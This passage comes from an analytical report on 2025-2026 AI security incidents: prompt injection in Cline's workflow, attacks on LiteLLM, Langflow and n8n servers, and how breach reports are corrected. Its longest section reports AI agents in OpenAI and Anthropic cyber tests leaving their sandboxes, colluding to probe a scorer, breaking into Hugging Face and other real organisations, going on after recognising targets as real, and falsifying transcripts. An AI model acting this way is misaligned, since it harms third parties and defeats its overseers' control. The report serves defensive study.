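The primary accounts are more cautious than LWN's summary about how the attacker got the token. LWN treats it as settled that a prompt in a bug report's title led directly to the theft. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker "could" have done through the workflow, then says that a third party used the token. Khan calls the workflow "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the attacker started there.

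The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong:

- Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release job between January 31 and February 3, of a kind that altered cache files would cause.
- *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) lists a series of test reports that someone opened and closed on Cline's repository up to January 31, from an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation.
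- The token used on February 17 was one that the nightly job could reach.

An attacker therefore probably used prompt injection to gain initial access and then relied on ordinary weaknesses in Cline's release process. However, nobody has published the injected text or a log of Claude acting on it.

An ordinary program that sorted bug reports by keyword would not have run a stranger's instructions, so AI seems to have made a real difference to that first step. Cline aptly calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the company's build machine. But Cline could have prevented the release without solving prompt injection, either by reading Khan's report in January or by deleting the right token in February.

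### Google's search of the public web

To find out how common these attacks are outside research, Google looked for known types of prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers first searched for typical phrases, then used Gemini to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally on its page. People reviewed the remaining results. The later steps were necessary because most of the initial matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

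Many of the real injections were pranks, such as invisible instructions for an AI tool to change its tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, some wanted AI tools to recommend their business, and some tried to keep AI tools away, in one case by sending them to a page of endless text.

Google found only a small number of pages with instructions meant to steal data. The techniques were less sophisticated than those researchers had already published, and the example Google gives appears to be a website owner's experiment. A number of pages contained instructions meant to make an agent delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought the attempt it examined was unlikely to work.

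Injections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could represent a few dozen pages or many thousands. Two data points are also too few to establish a trend, though Google expects attacks to become more common as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

The low level of sophistication may partly reflect the method, since a search for familiar phrases will find people who copy them but is likely to miss an attacker who writes something new. The archive also leaves out most social media, and no web crawl can reach the emails, support tickets and private documents that most of the demonstrations used. The survey is good evidence that skilled attackers had not spread hidden instructions widely across the public web by early 2026, but it provides little evidence about attacks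 aimed at a particular company.

The survey also doesn't show whether any agent followed the instructions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported the survey alongside similar findings from the security company Forcepoint. "Taking hold" is accurate if it means that people are planting text, but that doesn't mean any data was stolen.

### How well do filters and training work?

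Companies mainly try to protect models by training them to ignore instructions in the material they read and by adding filters that try to detect an attack before the models see it or act on it.

Training has helped. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, reports a test in which attackers succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt and about a third of the time when allowed ten. Ten independent attempts at 5% each would succeed about 40% of the time, so repetition accounts for much of the increase. Newer models may well do better.

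Khan's test also used Claude Opus 4.5, and the attack worked every time. The two results are compatible because a test like Anthropic's averages over many attacks, including weak ones, whereas Khan wrote instructions for one particular workflow. A real attacker would also keep the version that worked.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero, but they had mostly tested fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the defence.

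Results from 2026 support the same conclusion, but they come from Tenet, a company that sells protection for agents. Tenet reported that its forged Sentry errors worked about 85% of the time, and The Next Web adds that agents ran the code even when told to ignore untrusted data. In August, Tenet presented a related attack that succeeded in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code on a setup that Cloudflare recommends, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026). Ten attempts is a very small test, and Tenet chose the attack. Nutrient's agent, by contrast, recognised a forged report and refused, though one refusal doesn't show how often agents would refuse.

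Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks. Willison calls that a failing grade in web security and considers even a 99% filter "effectively worthless" against a determined attacker. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 different messages has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from failures should do better.

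Filters are still useful for everyday protection, so "worthless" goes too far. Most of the injections Google found were crude, and a filter that blocks crude attacks is useful while those are the most common kind. Filters also force a skilled attacker to make more attempts, which gives a company more chances to notice. But it would be a mistake to give an agent dangerous permissions because a filter seems to make them safe. Google's own security team is fairly modest about its defences. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

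### Limits that hold when the model is deceived

The alternative is to assume that an attacker will sometimes deceive the model, and to limit what it can do when that happens. A token restricted to one repository would have done this in the GitHub case, because GitHub's servers enforce the restriction regardless of the instructions in the planted bug report.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper that Willison reviewed, applies this idea to whole agents. Its main principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. For example, developers might limit the agent to a short list of safe actions, or make it settle its plan before it reads anything from outside.

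Debenedetti and colleagues built and tested a system of this kind, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model writes a plan using only the user's request. A separate model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks data from going anywhere the rules forbid. In the catering example, the caterer's line could affect a summary of the quote, but it couldn't add a step that opens the staff folder.

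CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent without its protections. That drop seems acceptable for an agent that handles payroll or source code. Some risk remains, because CaMeL relies on someone writing sensible rules, and planted text can still make a summary wrong.

Such limits also have to cover every route an attack could take, and several of the cases above show how easy it is to miss one. Rovo's administrators could turn off web search but not the tool that opened web addresses. Cline had restricted its workflow's permissions on GitHub but had overlooked the shared cache. Both restrictions worked as designed, but the attacks used routes they didn't cover.

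Willison advises people who connect ready-made tools themselves to avoid combining all three conditions. Research systems like CaMeL don't help them much, because only an agent's developer can build it that way. Companies can also keep passwords and keys off the machines where agents run, as Nutrient recommends, and block those machines from connecting to unfamiliar servers. Either step would have made the forged Sentry reports much less dangerous, even if the agent had treated them as genuine.

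Cline removed the AI workflow and decided that any future version would be read-only and unable to run commands. It also stopped using shared caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with credentials issued for each release.

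## Flaws in AI servers open to the internet

Someone who finds an AI server open to the internet can attack the server's own software without going through the model. The intruder at Cline, by contrast, probably needed an AI model to read a bug report first. Attackers have tried direct attacks on LiteLLM's gateway and on several programs for building and running agents, usually within days of learning about a flaw.

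### How a private server becomes public

A data scientist who wants to try Langflow, a tool for building agents by dragging components together, might start it on a rented cloud machine and give it an OpenAI key and a database password for the agents to use. If the machine has a public address and no firewall, anyone who scans the internet can find the program. The company's security staff may not know Langflow is running.

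Clark writes in *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), a report for Sysdig, that teams frequently set up AI gateways outside the normal security review, sometimes with keys to production accounts. The security-testing company Horizon3.ai warned that a single stray installation on a cloud machine is enough for a breach, as quoted in Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025).

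Some servers are open to the internet on purpose. Companies use n8n, a program that automates work across many applications, to publish forms and chatbots for their customers. Langflow can let the public use an agent without logging in. A flaw in the public part of such a server can expose the part meant to be private.

The access an outsider gains depends on the flaw. If the software doesn't check for a login before running a powerful function, a flaw called missing authentication, an outsider can use that function as the owner would. SQL injection can let an outsider read the database where a gateway stores its keys. The worst flaws let an outsider run code on the machine, which usually exposes the keys as well.

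### LiteLLM's two flaws

In spring 2026, a researcher told LiteLLM about an SQL injection flaw in its gateway. The flaw was in the code that checks callers' keys, so an attacker didn't need a valid key to exploit it. According to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could read the gateway's database and might be able to change it. LiteLLM released a fix before publishing an advisory on April 20.

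Sysdig saw the first attack early on April 26. Clark says this was 36 hours and seven minutes after GitHub added the advisory to its global database, which feeds many automated security alerts. LiteLLM had published its own advisory more than five days before the attack. An owner who followed LiteLLM's announcements therefore had much longer to update than one who waited for an automated alert.

The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold the gateway's own keys, its AI providers' keys and its environment variables. But Sysdig did not see anyone use a stolen key afterwards, and Clark calls the finding "not a confirmed compromise". CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on May 8, twelve days after that first attempt, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

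In June CISA listed a second LiteLLM flaw, a command injection flaw in a feature for testing MCP servers before connecting them. Anyone with even a low-level key to the gateway could use it to run commands on the gateway's machine. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, Horizon3.ai found that a separate flaw in one of LiteLLM's components could remove the need for a key. When CISA listed the command injection flaw, no details of the attacks were public, and nobody had confirmed that attackers were using it together with the component flaw.

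Both LiteLLM flaws count as exploited vulnerabilities, and neither has a named victim. The same release fixed both, so anyone who installed it in April was protected from the second flaw well before CISA listed it.

### Langflow and Ray

Langflow's 2025 flaw let strangers run code without logging in. Most Langflow servers on the internet required a login, but the flawed function didn't check for one. Horizon3.ai reported the flaw in February, and Langflow released a fix in late March. Another researcher published a working attack on April 9. Two days later, decoy servers run by the SANS Internet Storm Center began recording scans for the flaw, including some that tried to retrieve a password file.

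When CISA listed the flaw in May 2025, SecurityWeek noted that no information about the attacks was available. Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* later described how attackers searched for open Langflow servers, broke in and installed Flodrix, malware that makes a computer help flood other sites with traffic. In the case Trend Micro examined, the malware contacted its operators, then shut down and deleted itself because they had started it with an invalid setting. Trend Micro thinks the attackers were probably surveying servers to choose better targets later.

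A second Langflow flaw, disclosed on March 17, 2026, was in the feature that offers agents to the public. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports the first attempts to exploit it about 20 hours later, before anyone had published a working attack. The servers it describes were decoys that Sysdig had set up, although the article's full title says attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines". One intruder copied the decoys' environment variables and settings files, which is good evidence of what the intruder wanted but doesn't show that any company lost a key. CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on March 25, according to an update to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026).

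Ray, a framework that spreads AI computing across many machines, accepted jobs without a login. Since a job is code, anyone who could reach Ray could control its machines. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, denied that this was a flaw and disputed the vulnerability record, saying Ray was designed to run only inside a trusted network. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had for months been taking over Ray servers that were open to the internet.

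Anyscale had a point, because no program is safe if its owner ignores the conditions it was built for. But the dispute left owners in a bad position, because people generally expect an update to fix a dangerous flaw, and someone who installed every update could still have had an open Ray server.

### A perfect 10 that attackers mostly left alone

Security databases score flaws from 0 to 10 for severity, an estimate of how easy a flaw would be to exploit and how much damage that could do. The score does not measure whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Two flaws in n8n show how widely severity and actual exploitation can differ.

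The first flaw, nicknamed Ni8mare, became public on January 7, 2026 with the maximum severity score of 10. King (2026) explains in *The Ni8mare Test* that an attacker needs a form the owner has opened to the public and a way to get files back out of the server, which a standard installation doesn't provide. King's company, Horizon3.ai, checked its customers and found no exploitable configurations, even among those running affected versions. Companies that pay for security testing are probably more careful than most, so other owners' servers may have been exploitable.

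The second flaw had been public since December 2025. It scored 8.8 for severity, according to heise online's *n8n*, and an attacker needed a login to exploit it, but not an administrator's. *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform* (Lefton, 2026) reports that Akamai's decoy servers recorded a botnet trying to exploit the flaw in January. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on March 11, and NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* cites Akamai's report.

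Ni8mare was still not in the catalogue in July, according to *CVE-2026-21858 (GCVE-0-2026-21858)*, a record kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The record also shows that decoy servers were receiving probes for the flaw, and that another list had marked it as successfully exploited since February, with 70% confidence. This is thin evidence of exploitation, so it would be safer to describe Ni8mare as disclosed and probed, and to call only the 8.8 flaw exploited.

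The catalogue also has a low bar for what counts as exploitation. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts failed attempts and successful attacks on decoys, but not scanning, published test code or how easy the flaw is to exploit. SecurityWeek reports that CISA also buys threat intelligence that includes data from decoys. A listing therefore means that someone tried to use the flaw against a system they had no permission to enter, which is an excellent reason to install the update but not evidence that anyone lost data.

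GCVE, another vulnerability database, blurred this distinction when it recorded the LiteLLM SQL injection as "successful exploitation" with 80% confidence, citing only CISA's listing.

### Counting open servers

Companies such as Censys and Shodan constantly scan the internet and record which programs respond. Their counts often appear in headlines about new flaws. TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue*, for example, used a count by Shadowserver, a non-profit that runs similar scans. Two months later, the security company Intel 471 searched Shodan for n8n servers.

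| Software | Date | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | May 2025 | Censys scan, any version (Help Net Security) | About 470 |
| n8n | January 2026 | Censys scan, versions affected by Ni8mare (Censys) | 26,512 |
| n8n | January 8, 2026 | Shodan search, any version (King) | Over 70,000 |
| n8n | January 8, 2026 | Shodan search, servers with the chatbot component (King) | 76 |
| n8n | January 11, 2026 | Shadowserver scan, servers vulnerable to Ni8mare (TechRadar) | Almost 60,000 |
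| n8n | March 16, 2026 | Shodan search (Intel 471) | 71,537 |

Censys and Shadowserver counted servers with the same flaw in the same month, but one total is more than twice the other. The scanners evidently differ in what they find or how they count it, so any single figure is a rough estimate.

Even an exact count of these servers would not show how many were breached. A scanner can often see a program's version but not whether its owner has turned on the feature an attack needs. King's search for the chatbot component shows how much this can matter, but its result of 76 is not the number of servers at risk, because a chatbot is only one way to get files out of n8n. Some of the servers may also be decoys, like the fleet of vulnerable Langflow servers that Sysdig put online within hours of the 2026 disclosure.

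A scan can also understate the danger. If an intruder copies a server's keys before the owner installs the update, a later scan will show a safe server even though the intruder still has the keys.

In *Critical Vulnerability in n8n (CVE-2026-21858) affects Hosts in Bangladesh* (2026), Bangladesh's government response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, counted 35 addresses that either had an exploitable n8n server or showed signs of an attack. It said they indicated "compromise of vulnerable deployments". Because the count combines exposed servers with attacked ones, it may be that none of the 35 had been attacked.

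Wiz checked whether an example administrator key worked on LiteLLM gateways. This direct test is better evidence of exposure than a scan for version numbers.

### Old flaws and more valuable keys

An ordinary web application could have had almost any of these flaws, and none of the attacks required deceiving a model. Programmers have known how to prevent SQL injection for decades, and LiteLLM fixed its flaw with the standard method.

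Some attackers seem not to have cared much whether their targets were AI software. The botnet that tried to break into n8n also spread the same malware through home routers. Lefton finds the targeting of n8n notable because botnets usually attack routers and cameras, while an n8n server can give attackers deeper access to a company's network. But the botnet's operators may just have added another published flaw to their list.

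The LiteLLM attack is a better example of what AI changes. Clark says one row in a gateway's database may hold an OpenAI key with a monthly limit in the tens of thousands of dollars, an Anthropic key with administrator rights or a credential for Amazon's AI service, and compares the theft of such a database to the loss of a cloud account. An attacker who reads an ordinary web shop's database may get a lot of personal data, but probably not the ability to spend that much of the owner's money overnight.

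Agent builders such as Langflow and n8n are also vulnerable because they are designed to let users run their own code or commands on the server. One missing security check can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Ordinary automation software has the same problem, but many people are now installing agent builders quickly, and some of them have never had to run a server safely.

### What an update doesn't fix

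Installing an update fixes the flaw, but keys that an intruder has already copied still work because the AI provider or cloud company that issued them doesn't know they were stolen. Clark adds that LiteLLM's own keys also work from any IP address by default.

LiteLLM's notice about the SQL injection told owners of exposed gateways to update and to check their database's query history for signs of an attack. It did not tell them to replace their keys. Clark more sensibly advises replacing every key on any gateway that was open to the internet while it ran an affected version, even without proof of theft. A query history helps only if the database kept one, and a mistake in reading it could leave a thief with a working key. An attacker later used a master key that LiteLLM itself had exposed and never revoked.

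Replacing keys before installing the update would waste effort, since an attacker could steal the new ones the same way. If the flaw let strangers run code, the owner also has to check what they left behind. LevelBlue, a security company, recommends treating a confirmed Ni8mare attack as a compromise of the whole environment, because an intruder can alter n8n's automated tasks as well as steal its tokens. An altered task would keep running after the update.

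Updating quickly may not be enough either. Sysdig puts the typical time to install a patch at about 20 days, but attackers targeted the second Langflow flaw within 20 hours. Keeping the server on a private network protects it even from flaws that nobody has found yet, and Clark argues that AI gateways hold too many valuable keys to be exposed directly to the internet. Owners who need a public form or chatbot can't hide the whole server, but they can put the administrative part behind a separate login and give the server only the keys that its public tasks require.

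## AI agents that entered real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. Developers run such tests to find out how well a model can hack, and they usually turn off some of the safeguards that the public version has, because those would hide what the model can do. The test environment is then the main thing keeping the agent away from real targets.

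### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion into part of the company's production systems, which serve its users. The company had logged more than 17,000 events and judged that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible, but didn't know whose model the system used. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own.

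OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. Many of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

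OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without direct internet access, using only an internal service for installing software. These restrictions failed, partly because the service had flaws that nobody knew about. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

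OpenAI's August technical report gives the fullest account of the harm. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI later reported that an agent had downloaded a private file from a user's account. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Such tampering could have spread the harm to many more people. Agents also got into four accounts on other services using credentials already exposed on the internet.

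Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and had locked the agents out by July 13. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On July 20, the staff connected those agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the new intrusion began the next day. OpenAI now says some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

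OpenAI's first statement said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's scorer didn't make that check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

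### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing its own tests on July 23. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a search of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

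The same outside company had built all four tests. Claude's task in each was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a flag there. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore didn't have to break out of its test environment.

| Model | What it entered, and the harm | How it behaved |
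|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target; took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 outside systems installed; used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated |
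| Internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | Was unable to abort its task, then broke in |

By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the activity. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. If so, the package did far less damage than the malicious LiteLLM releases. These breaches are also confirmed, but by Anthropic's own investigation, and Anthropic has not named the victims.

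Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered the Meta case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Why the agents did it

#### A faulty test setup

Anthropic first explained the incidents as the result of badly set up tests. In July it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Good evidence supports part of this explanation. The connection was open although the instructions stated that there was none, and they never specified which systems were off limits. The Opus 4.7 incident began with a coincidence of names, and an ordinary scanning program given the same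 name could have hit the same real company.

But an open connection explains only how Claude could reach real systems, not why it attacked them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate, clearer case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

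OpenAI's setup was also at fault. The company gave persistent agents impossible tasks and didn't monitor their written reasoning during the tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

#### Ignoring signs that the target was real

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. It spent much of its session trying to open an account on PyPI, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Early on, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, but then decided it was probably in a simulation.

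Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise this evidence by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It has withdrawn its July claim that Claude attacked because it believed the targets were simulated, saying it relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

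Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%, which suggests that the model was not simply confused. Telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet did stop the upload by its original route, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do it instead.

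This explanation fits the internal research model better. That model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. It kept attacking in most of Anthropic's replays, though, so its decision to stop may have been luck. The explanation doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

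#### Pursuing the task past its limits

The agents at Hugging Face knew where they were. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the shared effort to cheat. In reasoning quoted by OpenAI, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then added "Yet goal solution." Some agents refused to take part after finding the others.

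OpenAI says that in a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded them for it. It thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in its tests. OpenAI also lists as a factor the agents' habit of adopting goals from one another, which none of the Claude incidents involved.

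Anthropic found a similar persistence in single agents. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone just before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. An instruction at the start of a session lasting many hours may therefore be much less effective than its author expects. Opus 4.7 responded better to limits and was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

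Of the three explanations, this one covers the most incidents, and AI made the biggest difference in them. An ordinary test program might attack the wrong address, but it wouldn't search another company's servers for clues about its own score.

Newer models seem to do better, though their rate of harmful action is still high. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

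### What California alleges

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices.

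California's suit and OpenAI's own reports both say that the break-in happened, that the agents ran with reduced safeguards and that OpenAI missed early signals. The state and the company disagree about what OpenAI knew and whether it deceived anyone. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The sightings in May and the alert in June give that claim some support, but no court has ruled on it.

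Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that, according to the suit, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit also says that OpenAI refused to give investigators the details. Without those details, the number is hard to interpret because it could include many minor lapses. In late July, OpenAI said that its review had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, though agents had used a few outside accounts in other tests.

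An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support that claim, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

### Who holds the records

The developers have detailed records of what the agents did in these incidents, along with the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Investigators of an ordinary breach have only the logs that survive, and they rarely learn why the intruder acted as they did. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always include everything that affects its actions. OpenAI's agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, apparently as experiments.

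The developers also decide who sees the records, and they have an interest in the conclusions. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, agreed on seven questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and say that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But the agreement excluded the extent of the security compromise and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation. The account of the damage at Hugging Face therefore comes from the two companies and their advisers.

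Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although it was one of the two models they were investigating. They found several errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the most worrying incident. It said in July that it was withholding the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected. In September it announced an agreement that lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question its employees. Anthropic had already found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, in a set that its first search had missed.

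## How incident accounts are written, repeated and corrected

Most people learn about a breach from an article, which often relies on a company's notice or on another article. Details change as writers repeat them. The Vercel breach of April 2026 is a good example because both companies involved published statements, dozens of writers retold those statements, and the security company Trend Micro published a detailed analysis that it corrected a day later.

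### Who had the evidence

Evidence of a breach usually begins with logs, the automatic records of what happened on a system. Vercel could search its own logs for events such as someone reading an environment variable, but it couldn't see inside Context.ai's AWS environment, where the intruder probably took the token. Context.ai couldn't see inside Vercel's systems, and it acknowledged in its *Security Incident Response Statement* that it relied partly on Vercel to recognise the token theft.

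Both companies' statements are primary accounts because each company had direct access to evidence, but that evidence covered only part of the attack. Where the statements agree, one may partly be repeating the other.

A first notice often contains very little. On April 19 Vercel acknowledged unauthorised access to "certain internal Vercel systems" and said that a limited subset of customers was affected. It didn't give a cause, name a supplier or specify what the intruder had reached. Vercel added the origin of the attack that evening.

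Security companies had very different amounts of evidence. Mandiant worked for Vercel and CrowdStrike worked for Context.ai, so they probably saw the logs, but the public has mostly learned their findings from their clients. Hudson Rock had records from one infected machine. It collects data that criminals have stolen with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, session cookies and tokens from a computer. Trend Micro worked from public information, so its analysis is a secondary account, though readers could mistake it for an investigation because it is long and technical.

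Reporters can ask questions, but they don't always get answers. Vercel declined to answer questions for CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*, and The Stack got no reply from Vercel, Context.ai or Hudson Rock. A program that summarises the resulting articles usually has only their text, so any doubt a reporter leaves out will also be missing from the summary.

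### Trend Micro's two versions

In its April 20 version, Trend Micro described an intrusion that had lasted about 22 months. It marked the main steps "CONFIRMED" and cited either Vercel's bulletin or Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, for each. The next day it replaced the dates and acknowledged that it had overstated how far the breach reached.

| Point | Version of April 20 | Version of April 21 |
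|---|---|---|
| Start of the intrusion | Around June 2024 | Around February 2026 |
| Time until disclosure | About 22 months | About two months |
| How the intruder entered Context.ai | Unknown | Lumma Stealer malware, "CONFIRMED" |
| Entry to the employee's Google account | Late 2024 to early 2025 | March 2026 |
| Entry to Vercel's systems | Early to mid-2025 | March to April 2026 |
| Data offered for sale | Around February 2025, unverified | Around April 2026, unverified |
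| Reach | A "platform-wide exposure event" | A limited subset of customers' projects |
| Google's logs of the earliest activity | Probably gone | Probably still available |
| Logs customers should search | From June 2024 | From February 2026 |
| Encryption of ordinary variables | Contradictory | Still contradictory |

Context.ai's statement, published the day before Trend Micro's first version, already ruled out the original dates. The stolen tokens belonged to users of a product that Context.ai launched in June 2025, so nobody could have used one to enter a Vercel employee's account in early 2025. Trend Micro apparently hadn't seen the statement, because it listed as unknown whether Context.ai had published a report. The corrected version still lists this as unknown, although it cites Context.ai's bulletin several times.

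The correction doesn't explain where the June 2024 date came from. Trend Micro had credited it to Rauch, but none of the remarks it quotes from him include the date. Perhaps Trend Micro meant the "CONFIRMED" label to apply only to the events. Rauch did confirm that someone had taken over the employee's account. But the label was in the same row as the date, so a reader would naturally have thought the date was confirmed too.

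Trend Micro drew the same lesson from two different timelines. On April 20 it wrote that 22 months without detection showed how hard this kind of intrusion is to notice, and on April 21 that the attacker's rapid progress in two months showed the same thing. The conclusion may well be right, but if it fits both durations equally well, neither duration is much evidence for it.

The practical harm was probably small. A customer who followed the first version would have searched far too many months of logs, including the right ones. A more serious risk was that a company would not look for the earliest activity because Trend Micro had written that the evidence was "likely gone".

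Trend Micro corrected itself quickly and listed the main changes in a dated note at the top of its article, which is more than many publishers do. But the note also presented the malware infection at Context.ai as fact, although it hadn't been established.

### Were the variables encrypted?

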